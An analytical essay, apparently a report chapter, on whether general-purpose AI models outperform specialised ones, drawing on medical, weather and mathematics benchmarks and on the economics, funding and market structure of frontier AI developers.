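Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that general systems are inefficient because a model has limited capacity, and capacity used for poetry is unavailable for proteins. Training on many tasks can also make a model worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem.

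The theorem is the weakest part of their argument because it covers all possible problems, including vast numbers that are pure noise. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks suit that structure well. Whether breadth helps or hurts then depends on which tasks a developer combines. Hernandez and colleagues' results fit this, since training on general text helped with Python when Python data was scarce but hurt small models when Python data was plentiful.

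The evidence for specialisation is stronger in data that are not naturally text, such as tables, networks of connections and measurements over time. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviewed 186 papers and found that language models had not generally replaced specialised designs. In one study it describes, researchers removed the language model from three well-known forecasting systems, which then did as well or better with up to 1,000 times less training and running time. Language models were competitive in some cases, such as making predictions from very few examples. Rezaee found no experiment that directly measures the remaining gap, so the gap could shrink as language models grow.

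Running costs also favour smaller models, because a general model answering a coding question still carries unrelated knowledge, such as Roman history. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds data quality to the scaling law and finds that better data allow a smaller model to reach the same loss, which helps fields with well-edited texts. *AgentCompress* (2026) compresses the model according to the task. It reports cutting the cost of scientific work by AI agents by 65% to 71%, with quality between 94% and 96%, which suggests that much of the work did not need the full model.

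Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose going further by replacing giant models with "societies" of small expert ones. A question about a new drug might go to a legal model and a biochemistry model, which would then reconcile their answers. They expect this to use far less energy and to give deeper reasoning within each field. But their design still needs a small general-purpose model to divide up the question and route the parts.

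Some general models already contain a similar division of labour. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts, so it can be very large without using all of its parameters each time. Goldfeder and colleagues see this as an admission that specialisation works. *Ban&Pick* (2025) found that some experts in the Qwen3 models mattered especially for mathematics or code, while others served general reasoning. Strengthening only the general experts improved results on tests that were not tied to a single field. In these models, specialised experts seem to work best alongside general ones.

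Qi and colleagues' market is the most direct test of a generalist against specialists. To answer questions about company finances, they created specialists that could each use only one of four tools, such as a search engine, and then added a generalist that could use all four. The generalist multiplied briefly after about ten tasks but soon fell back to a single copy, while the more successful kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight copies each. The researchers say this happened because the specialists developed precise instructions for their own part of the work, while the generalist's instructions became broad and vague.

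All of these agents ran on the same general-purpose language model and differed only in their instructions and tools. The specialists' success is therefore a reason to give a general model a narrow role, as the start-up with the medical assistant does. It is weak evidence about whether a model trained only on finance would have done as well.

### Broad training, narrow products

The technical argument is a good explanation of why developers train on broad data. When a field has little data of its own, or its skills build on more basic ones, broad training can be the best way to make even a product that does one job. But a developer could then prune the model and sell only a legal or medical version. Neither the scaling law nor the research on transfer shows that the finished product has to do everything.

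As with the medical assistant, sales of those narrow products would still help pay for the general models they are built on. The technical argument can therefore explain much of the investment in general models, but not the decision to sell them as general products or the goal of building AGI.

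## Do general models beat specialised tools in practice?

Medicine is the best field for testing the technical argument, because researchers have given the same questions to general models and to systems built for doctors. The results depend on the type of specialised system. General models usually beat models trained further on medical text, but products that search the medical literature before answering have beaten general chatbots in several 2026 comparisons. Specialised models also do well on medical images.

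### Models trained on medical text

In 2023, a small medical model could still outperform a general one. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that models with 345 million parameters, some of them trained on hospital notes, substantially outperformed general models that were given only a prompt. A year later, *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) found that GPT-4 outperformed every other language model tested, medical or general, on every dataset. Medical training still helped when models were the same size, since medical versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 reasoned better about clinical cases than the original. GPT-4 was also poor at the narrow task of picking out disease names in a text, scoring 71.3 out of 100, while the best existing system scored 90.0.

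By 2025 the larger general models had a clear lead. *BRIDGE* (2025) ranked 95 models on text from clinical practice, and the best medical one, Google's MedGemma-27B, came 14th.

All such tests have a problem called contamination. If the questions are public, a model may have seen the answers during training. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, tried to avoid this by collecting new cases every week from four online communities where verified doctors answer medical questions. The researchers, from Lehigh University, Imperial College London, Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital, had 2,756 cases in English and Chinese by February 2026. A language model turned each doctor's advice into a checklist, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers of 38 models against it. These are some of the scores:

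| Model | Type | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.1 | General | 28.3% |
| Baichuan M3 | Medical | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 18.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General | 17.0% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 5.9% |

GPT-5.2 beat every medical model. But one medical model, Baichuan M3, beat Google's and Anthropic's general models, so Yan and colleagues overstate the result when they write that general models consistently outperform medical ones. The grader, GPT-4.1, is also a concern because it comes from the same company as GPT-5.2, and its scores for whole cases correlated only moderately (0.54) with those of two physicians who checked 50 cases.

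### The comparison that clinical tools lost

Yan and colleagues did not test the products that American doctors use most. The best known is OpenEvidence, which searches medical papers and guidelines, then has a language model write an answer from what it found (retrieval-augmented generation). UpToDate Expert AI is a rival from the publisher Wolters Kluwer.

In June 2026 Vishwanath and colleagues published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* in the journal Nature Medicine. They work at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, and the University of Texas at Austin, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. They used 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA), 500 items from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI developed with physicians,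 and 100 queries that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers to those queries from 1 to 4 without knowing which system wrote them. Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article on the German news site heise, gives the results:

| System | Exam questions correct | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
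| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The AI summary at the top of a Google search scored 3.27 on the real queries, about the same as the two medical products. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of those queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. The physicians' safety ratings did not differ significantly between systems.

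OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It argued that the models may have trained on the questions in MedQA and HealthBench, since both are public, and that HealthBench rewards style. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, says the language models that do the grading "tend to reward family resemblance". The results fit that suspicion, because OpenAI's model led by almost nine points on HealthBench, which OpenAI created, but came second on the other two tests. The paper's peer reviewers had also worried about this circularity, and the researchers added the 100 real queries in response.

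Those queries are the best part of the study because they were not public, so no model could have memorised the answers. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports that two outside experts found this comparison the most compelling. But 100 queries from one hospital is a small sample, and the researchers published only examples, so nobody else can repeat the test.

OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power an in-house medical AI and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal requires. Both sides had something to gain from the result. Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence had itself advertised a perfect score on the licensing exam a year earlier.

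### The comparison that OpenEvidence won

Three days after the Nature Medicine paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) reported the result later that month in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They work at UC San Francisco, Harvard, Stanford and other institutions, and none is affiliated with OpenEvidence. But the company helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions from its own users, ran the survey and paid the doctors who took part. Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which.

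The researchers used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty saw two anonymous answers side by side and said which was better on five measures. In all, 149 doctors from 36 states made 1,156 comparisons. The researchers report a win difference, which is the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. A system that won 45%, lost 20% and tied the rest would score +25. In the main analysis, doctors saw the answers without citations:

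| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

OpenEvidence also led on completeness and on how easily a doctor could verify the answer. Doctors with no OpenEvidence account still preferred its answers for accuracy (+22.6), so familiarity with the product does not explain the result. OpenEvidence also won on a sample of HealthBench questions, though by a smaller margin (+14.1 for accuracy). GPT-5.5 did poorly partly because doctors tended to prefer longer answers, and its answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

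The sample of doctors is a weakness, because OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 and only 1.2% finished the survey. The general models could search the web, but the researchers gave them little instruction on how to answer a doctor. A hospital that wrote good instructions might narrow the gap.

### Two tests with other questions

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on clinical tools, because its questions weren't written by users of either OpenEvidence or a chatbot. The researchers, mostly at Stanford and Harvard, started from 100 cases based on real requests that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much harm doing or omitting them would cause.

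In the July 2026 version, the researchers tested 20 general and medical language models and four clinical products, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. The products made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and the language models in 8.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Most severe errors were omissions. The grading software was strict and often counted advice as missing when an answer only implied it, so the error rates may be too high for every system. The software ran on Google's general models, so any resulting bias should have favoured general models over the products.

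Wu and colleagues also found that a prompt asking for complete advice improved the general models and made the clinical products worse, probably because the products already had careful instructions built in. The products still performed better overall. Teams of general models from different companies could also outperform a single model if a strong model did the final review. So part of the products' advantage may come from how their makers set up the system rather than from extra medical training.

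*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from China, tested eight general models and two medical systems on 1,536 items in Chinese. The medical systems came first and second overall, with Baichuan-M4 scoring 0.563 out of 1 and OpenEvidence 0.449, just ahead of the general model Kimi-K3 at 0.446. OpenEvidence came first on full laboratory reports from real patients but seventh on short cases that stated the clinical question. The marking may have helped systems that habitually cite sources, because some points required naming a supporting guideline, which the prompts had not asked for. OpenEvidence also scored highest on calculations and on applying a rule to the patient.

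### Why the results differ

The choice of questions probably matters most. General models won on queries from doctors using a general model, and OpenEvidence won on queries from its own users. People learn what a tool is good at and ask it those kinds of questions. Oermann told Palmer that the OpenEvidence questions were also far longer, but the 20 samples that Feng and colleagues printed are each one sentence or less.

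Exam questions are now a poor way to compare leading systems. All ten systems in Zhao and colleagues' study answered between 311 and 318 of 319 multiple-choice questions correctly, but the best earned less than half the available points on real laboratory reports.

Retrieval alone does not fully explain OpenEvidence's advantage over general models. When Yan and colleagues let models look up medical documents, the small general model Qwen3-14B improved from 8.7% to 15.5% on new cases, but GPT-5.2 only rose from 36.8% to 37.2%. The general models in Feng and colleagues' study had web search and still lost to OpenEvidence. Its advantage may lie in which documents it searches and how it presents them. When doctors could see the citations, its lead on source quality grew from 38.8 to 59.3 points. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues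 (2026) checked 4,979 of its references and confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the references supported the claims.

The judging differed too. The twelve physicians in the NYU study scored each answer on its own, with no known matching to their specialties, while Feng and colleagues' doctors compared pairs of answers in their own field. Feng and colleagues also had language models make the same comparisons, and GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers. That is a reason to trust the human ratings in both studies more than the automated scores.

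The companies that make the clinical products don't publish their base models or training methods, so nobody outside them knows which models the products run on. If OpenEvidence runs on a general model, its win shows the value of a narrow product but isn't evidence against general training. A study of answers also cannot settle which system is better for patients. The MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health.

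### Medical images

Specialised training has a clearer advantage with images. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (Sellergren et al., 2025) compared the general model Gemma 3 with a version trained further on medical images and text. Both had 4 billion parameters. When grading eye disease from photographs of the retina, the general model was right 14% of the time and the medical one 65%. On slides of human tissue, the scores were 37% and 70%.

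MedGemma had trained on these kinds of image, and both models were small, so a much larger general model might close some of the gap. By contrast, a larger MedGemma model scored only 5.9% on Yan and colleagues' written cases. The web is full of writing about medicine, but labelled photographs of diseased retinas are much scarcer and are mostly kept in hospital archives.

Narrow imaging tools have also done well in clinics. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used software built to read mammograms found 29% more cancers and did 44% less reading than those without it. The trial compared the software with ordinary practice, not with a general model.

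### Weather, mathematics and software

Weather forecasting, like medical imaging, favours specialised models. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of weather records. GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. The European weather centre that makes the physics-based forecast has run its own AI model alongside it since 2025. Chatbots hardly compete at turning millions of measurements into millions of predictions. They are more useful for explaining a forecast or running GraphCast for a user.

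Some breadth of training may help even in weather forecasting. Bodnar and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model for the Earth system*, first trained a model on many kinds of weather and climate data, then adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of cyclones. It beat existing forecasts in all three. But the model was trained only on data about the Earth system, not on general text or computer code.

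In mathematics, specialised systems took the lead and then lost it within a year. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some problems. In July 2025 a version of Google's general model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours. This version had some extra training on mathematics, so it was not purely general.

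General models have since taken on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a property such as never crashing with a memory error. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Claude, Anthropic's general model, wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. For one library for RISC-V computer chips, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

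This kind of work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, although its developers proved much more about it than Claude did about a typical library. A proof checker, which is a narrow program, confirms every step of Claude's proofs, so nobody has to trust Anthropic's account of their quality. Writing the proofs suits a general model because each library has its own style and purpose, and understanding it takes broad knowledge of code, while checking the proofs is the same mechanical job every time.

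### Which tasks favour a specialised system

Specialised models tend to win when the data are images or measurements instead of text, the field has plenty of examples, and the task stays the same, as with reading mammograms or forecasting the weather. A doctor's question about a patient with several illnesses doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. On such questions, general models usually beat medical models, or catch up with them when a larger general model comes out.

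Whether a computer can check the answer is a less reliable guide to which kind of system will do better. Narrow systems mastered chess and Go, where the result is easy to check. Proofs are just as easy to check, yet general models have done very well at them, perhaps because proving something depends so much on understanding the problem and choosing an approach.

For written work, specialisation seems to help more in the product than in the model. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, but takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion. A lookup needs a reliable source he can check, while a tricky case needs reasoning about details that may not fit any one guideline.

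A specialised product also has an advantage over a specialised model when general models improve quickly. The maker of a medical product can switch to a newer general model and keep its library, instructions and customers, while the maker of a medical model has to train it again to keep up, which is expensive.

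## Do costs and market structure favour one broad product?

A general-purpose model can be the better business even if specialised models do each job slightly better, because its developer pays to train it only once. Whether this saves money depends on how many fields the model serves and what it costs to adapt and run it in each one.

### How many fields pay for a general model

Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to develop plus $5 million to adapt to each field, while a narrow model costs $30 million per field. The general model saves $25 million per field, so it must serve 40 fields to recover its development cost. If it also costs $20 million more per field to run than a narrow model, the saving falls to $5 million and it must serve 200 fields.

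| Fields | Narrow models | General model | General model with higher running costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $300 million | $1,050 million | $1,250 million |
| 40 | $1,200 million | $1,200 million | $2,000 million |
| 100 | $3,000 million | $1,500 million | $3,500 million |
| 200 | $6,000 million | $2,000 million | $6,000 million |

The threshold also rises if general models go out of date quickly. Suppose a developer has to build and adapt a new general model after one year, while narrow models last for two. Excluding the extra running costs, the general route then costs $2,000 million plus $10 million per field over two years, and it needs 100 fields to break even.

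Even when a general model saves money, its developer may not keep the savings. A company in one of these fields can spend $30 million on its own model, or $5 million on adapting the general one plus a fee to its developer, so it will pay a fee of up to $25 million. But if two developers offer similar models and undercut each other until the fee is $10 million, the customer keeps $15 million of the $25 million saving, and each developer needs fees from 100 fields rather than 40 to recover its $1,000 million.

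### What the accounts show

OpenAI's accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained, give some idea of the real costs. This table uses the figures in Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* to work out what OpenAI spent for each dollar of revenue:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue (probably mostly running the models), per $1 of revenue | $0.72 | $0.57 |
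| Research and development, per $1 of revenue | $2.11 | $1.47 |
| Sales and marketing, per $1 of revenue | $0.30 | $0.44 |

OpenAI's research and development costs fell relative to sales, as economies of scale would predict, but its operating loss still grew from $8.78 billion to $20.92 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost another $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

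Anthropic has come much closer to covering its costs. Its spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, as Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*.

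This is good evidence of economies of scale, but weaker evidence of economies of scope. Much of Anthropic's growth came from businesses using its model, Claude, to write software and do office work. Existing customers also spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. A company could get the same fall in unit costs by selling a lot of one product. Testing for economies of scope would require knowing how much each new field adds to costs, which can't be worked out from these totals.

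OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $10 billion per gigawatt of computing capacity in both 2024 and 2025, which gives another reason for caution. Capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts to 1.9, while revenue rose from $6 billion to $20 billion, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples*. If serving more kinds of customer had made the computers much more productive, revenue per gigawatt might have risen. But falling prices could have hidden such a gain, and OpenAI uses some of the capacity for research.

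Long-term contracts may give developers a stronger reason to broaden their products. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon through 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Once a developer has to pay for the computers, serving an extra customer on an idle machine costs little more than the electricity. A broad product can use the same chips to answer an accountant's questions in the afternoon and analyse a drug company's data overnight. But demand may fall short, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a company that buys capacity for tenfold annual growth could go bankrupt if it gets only fivefold growth.

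None of this explains why OpenAI first chose general-purpose AI. In 2019 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience that "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue." According to *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), he planned to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn investors a return. OpenAI had raised money for general AI before it had any revenue or any evidence that breadth would lower its costs.

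### The theory of general-purpose technologies

The standard economic theory of inventions that many industries use comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1992). They define a general-purpose technology as one that spreads to many sectors, has a lot of room for improvement, and makes research in those sectors more productive. Their examples include the steam engine, the electric motor and the computer.

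Improvements to a general-purpose technology and new uses for it raise each other's value. A better language model makes it worthwhile for a law firm to build a contract checker, and the firm's fees help pay for the next model, which also helps hospitals. The law firm doesn't count the hospitals' benefit when it decides how much to spend. Similarly, the developer doesn't count value it can't collect. Suppose an improvement costs $100 million and is worth $10 million to each of 30 customers, but the developer can collect only 30% of that value. The developer would not make the improvement, because it would earn only $90 million of the $300 million total.

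For this reason Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect innovation to be "too little, too late" on both sides when developers and users deal only through ordinary sales. Uncertainty makes the problem worse, because each side has to guess what the other will build. Their prediction could hold even in an industry that is raising hundreds of billions of dollars, because "too little" means less than the total benefit would justify. The argument leaves out harms, however, and a developer may invest too much in an improvement that puts outsiders at risk.

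The developer can keep more of the value by owning some of the uses as well. When it announced its $122 billion funding round, OpenAI (2026) made this kind of case for its planned "superapp", which would combine ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and web browsing. It argued that users don't want disconnected tools, and that a single product would let it improve faster and capture more of the value that agents create. This is a company's pitch to investors, but it gives a reason to sell one broad product, which the technical argument did not.

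The theory doesn't require a single product. The electric motor is a general-purpose technology, yet lifts and toothbrushes use different motors. OpenAI also sells more than one model. In October 2026 it launched GPT-6.1 Terra for high-volume work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two other models in its range.

### Few competitors, but fierce competition

High fixed costs tend to favour large companies. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue that economies of scale and scope could concentrate the market for foundation models. They also consider tipping, in which a small lead grows until one company dominates, and vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, such as data centres, models and final products. The published version (2025) raises the possibility of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply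 more cheaply than several can.

But the market in November 2024 was highly competitive. Sixteen AI labs had produced models better than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 20 months earlier. On a leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers, the top model had just a 55.3% chance of beating the second. OpenAI had cut its cost per unit of output by 92%.

Many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which companies selling nearly identical products undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost, leaving nothing to pay for training. A developer can accept these losses for a while if it expects to have fewer rivals or a better product later, but someone has to cover them in the meantime.

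Old models also lose value quickly. The original GPT-4's rating on the same leaderboard implied that it would beat the best model of November 2024 only about 29% of the time. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) includes this loss of value in a mathematical model of the industry. In it, customers care how an AI model compares with its competitors, so when one company improves its model, the others' models lose value even though they work as well as before. Companies therefore have to keep paying the large fixed cost.

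Zhang and Zhang also model a way for one company to win outright. A better model attracts more users, whose feedback makes it better still. The market tips if companies learn from this feedback faster than it goes out of date. Their result comes from theory and simulation, so it doesn't establish that the real market meets this condition.

No single company had come to dominate the market by late 2025. OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50% in 2023 to 25%, while Anthropic had 32% and Google had 20%, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025), which gives no source for the figures. If those numbers are right, customers were willing to switch, but these three companies still had 77% of the market.

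Owning other parts of the business, such as cloud services, may help a few AI companies stay ahead. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) points out that a cloud company can reserve scarce chips for itself and add its model to software that people already use. Cheaper computing and freely downloadable models make it easier for new companies to enter the market, but they still depend on the same chips and clouds.

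Many early entrants failed to keep up. In early 2024 the research firm S&P Global listed 14 front-runners in generative AI, most of them model developers. By February 2026 nine had stalled and been overtaken by newer or larger rivals, according to its *Generative AI funding* (2026). Of the ten that had raised the most money, three had gone bankrupt, lost their key staff to a larger company or been left much diminished. S&P measured success by growth in valuation, which it admits is crude. It also gives no comparable figure for narrow start-ups, so we can't tell whether general developers fail more often. But the result fits a market where companies must pay a large fixed cost repeatedly and only a few can raise the money.

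### Why large funds need large markets

The size of venture funds may also push money towards companies with very broad ambitions, because even a successful narrow AI company can add little to a large fund's returns. Suppose a $5 billion fund owns 10% of a start-up that sells for $1 billion. The fund receives $100 million, so it would need 50 such sales to return its investors' money. A $200 million fund with the same stake would recover half its money in one sale.

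An investment in a successful general-purpose developer can affect the returns of a fund of any size. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at a value of about $2 trillion, so a 0.25% stake was worth about $5 billion.

S&P Global reports that very large rounds go to a few foundation-model companies, while small early rounds go to specialists in fields such as law and healthcare. This split fits the arithmetic above, but specialists also need less money, so they would raise smaller rounds even if every venture fund were the same size.

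The arithmetic favours products with large markets, and a narrow product can have one. Anysphere, whose coding assistant serves one profession, rose in valuation from $2.6 billion to $29.3 billion during 2025. A 10% stake sold at the higher valuation would return 59% of a $5 billion fund. Self-driving cars are another narrow product with a huge potential market.

A high valuation also makes it harder for investors to earn a good return. OpenAI closed the first $11 billion of a new round in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. An investor in that round who wants to triple their money needs OpenAI to be worth at least $3.75 trillion, and it is hard to imagine a company reaching that value by selling to one profession. Some investors hesitated, and OpenAI, which had sought at least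 $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, cut its target after AI shares fell.

Venture funds also supplied only a small part of the largest round, the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment company SoftBank provided $110 billion of it. An explanation of that round has to include why Amazon and Nvidia wanted to finance a customer.

### Why suppliers finance their customers

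Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. The other $35 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). At the same time, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its contract with Amazon's cloud business (OpenAI, 2026) and agreed to use about 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia invested $30 billion, and OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) describes an accompanying deal for 5 gigawatts of computing on Nvidia's systems.

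Such a deal can be cheaper for the supplier than it looks. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make, the chip maker has given up $4 billion for shares that nominally cost it $10 billion. This is a bargain only if it could not have sold those chips to someone else at full price. When chips are scarce and other buyers would take them, the supplier may care more about keeping a large customer. OpenAI also buys from Nvidia's competitor AMD and is developing its own chip with Broadcom, so Nvidia has reason to worry about losing its business. Amazon gained a prominent user for its Trainium chips and became the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents.

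The investment works like a discount for the developer, which gets computing power now and pays partly in shares. The supplier keeps its official prices high for everyone else. The developer can then charge its own customers less than it otherwise would, which helps application companies that rent its model but hurts anyone selling a narrow model without such backing. A company that trains a mammogram reader on a few hundred chips is probably too small for Nvidia to finance, and extra demand from the financed developers may also raise the price it pays for chips.

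This investment also makes demand harder to measure. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, received close to half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. S&P Global warns that deals like these inflate technology companies' earnings and concentrate risk in a small group of firms. If OpenAI's growth slowed, Microsoft could lose a customer and see its investment fall in value at the same time.

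Anthropic has similar ties. Google has invested about $23 billion in it and promised up to $20 billion more, well under half of what Anthropic has committed to spend with Google. When Anthropic went public, seven technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Micron, bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). In other deals, a separate company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt.

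But customers, rather than suppliers, had covered most of Anthropic's costs by June 2026. It had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the filing that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The bigger risk comes from its nearly $900 billion of future computing commitments.

The telecoms boom of the 1990s shows that such bets can fail even when the technology succeeds. Marciniak reports that capital spending by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. Several companies collapsed, though internet traffic kept growing and later businesses used their cables. AI chips go out of date much faster than cables, so less of the investment would remain useful after a similar crash. However, much of today's spending comes from companies that already make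 large profits.

### Will model makers or application companies keep the profits?

Investors disagree about who will profit. S&P Global expects general models to become commodities, which buyers choose mainly on price, and sees money moving towards products for particular fields. A rival can't easily copy a hospital's records, approvals and habits, while a start-up can switch to a cheaper underlying model. In the earlier made-up example, the maker of a medical assistant paid $30 of every $100 to a model developer. If price competition halves that fee, the maker keeps another $15.

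Others expect model makers to do better. In Zhang and Zhang's model, application companies can fall into a "wrapper trap", in which the general model improves until it does more of what their products added, giving customers less reason to pay for them. PitchBook argues that Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, is now so deeply embedded in customers' software systems that they won't switch just because a rival scores better on a benchmark. That would protect Anthropic from the price competition that Korinek and Vipra described.

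Cloud companies earn money from both Claude and its competitors. They keep a fee when a customer buys Claude through their marketplaces. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and June 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also make or sell competing models, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they could favour their own.

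Revenue in 2026 partly supports the case for model makers, but Anthropic's success depends heavily on coding. PitchBook credits Claude Code with 54% of the market for coding tools in large businesses, and warns that Anthropic would suffer if that market stopped growing or split among specialised tools. Claude Code is also an application, so Anthropic earns both the model fee and the profit on the product. OpenAI is trying to do the same in other fields. It has bought Torch, a health data start-up, and sells a version of ChatGPT for investment banking and equity research.

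## How much is it worth to replace labour instead of assisting it?

Companies may also pursue general-purpose AI because they hope to sell finished work, which could earn far more than selling tools to workers. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre gives this as the reason companies want AGI rather than just better AI, though he says most of them avoid discussing it in public. Other kinds of AI can make workers more productive, but AGI could replace them one for one. In his view, the companies expect employers to pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a worker, which is more than the worker would pay for a productivity tool.

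Suppose an employee costs $80,000 a year and produces work worth the same amount. A tool that adds 10% to the employee's output is worth up to $8,000 a year, while a system that does the whole job for $10,000 saves the employer $70,000. But the gap shrinks if the tool is very good or the replacement is unreliable:

| What the employer buys | Value of the work | Cost of checking and mistakes | Most the employer would pay |
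| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool that adds 10% to output | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Tool that adds 50% to output | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Reliable replacement | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Unreliable replacement | $80,000 | $45,000 | $35,000 |

A good tool can also replace labour indirectly. If ten workers each become 25% more productive, eight of them can do the work of ten, and the employer can save two salaries. So Aguirre's contrast is greatest for tools that help only a little.

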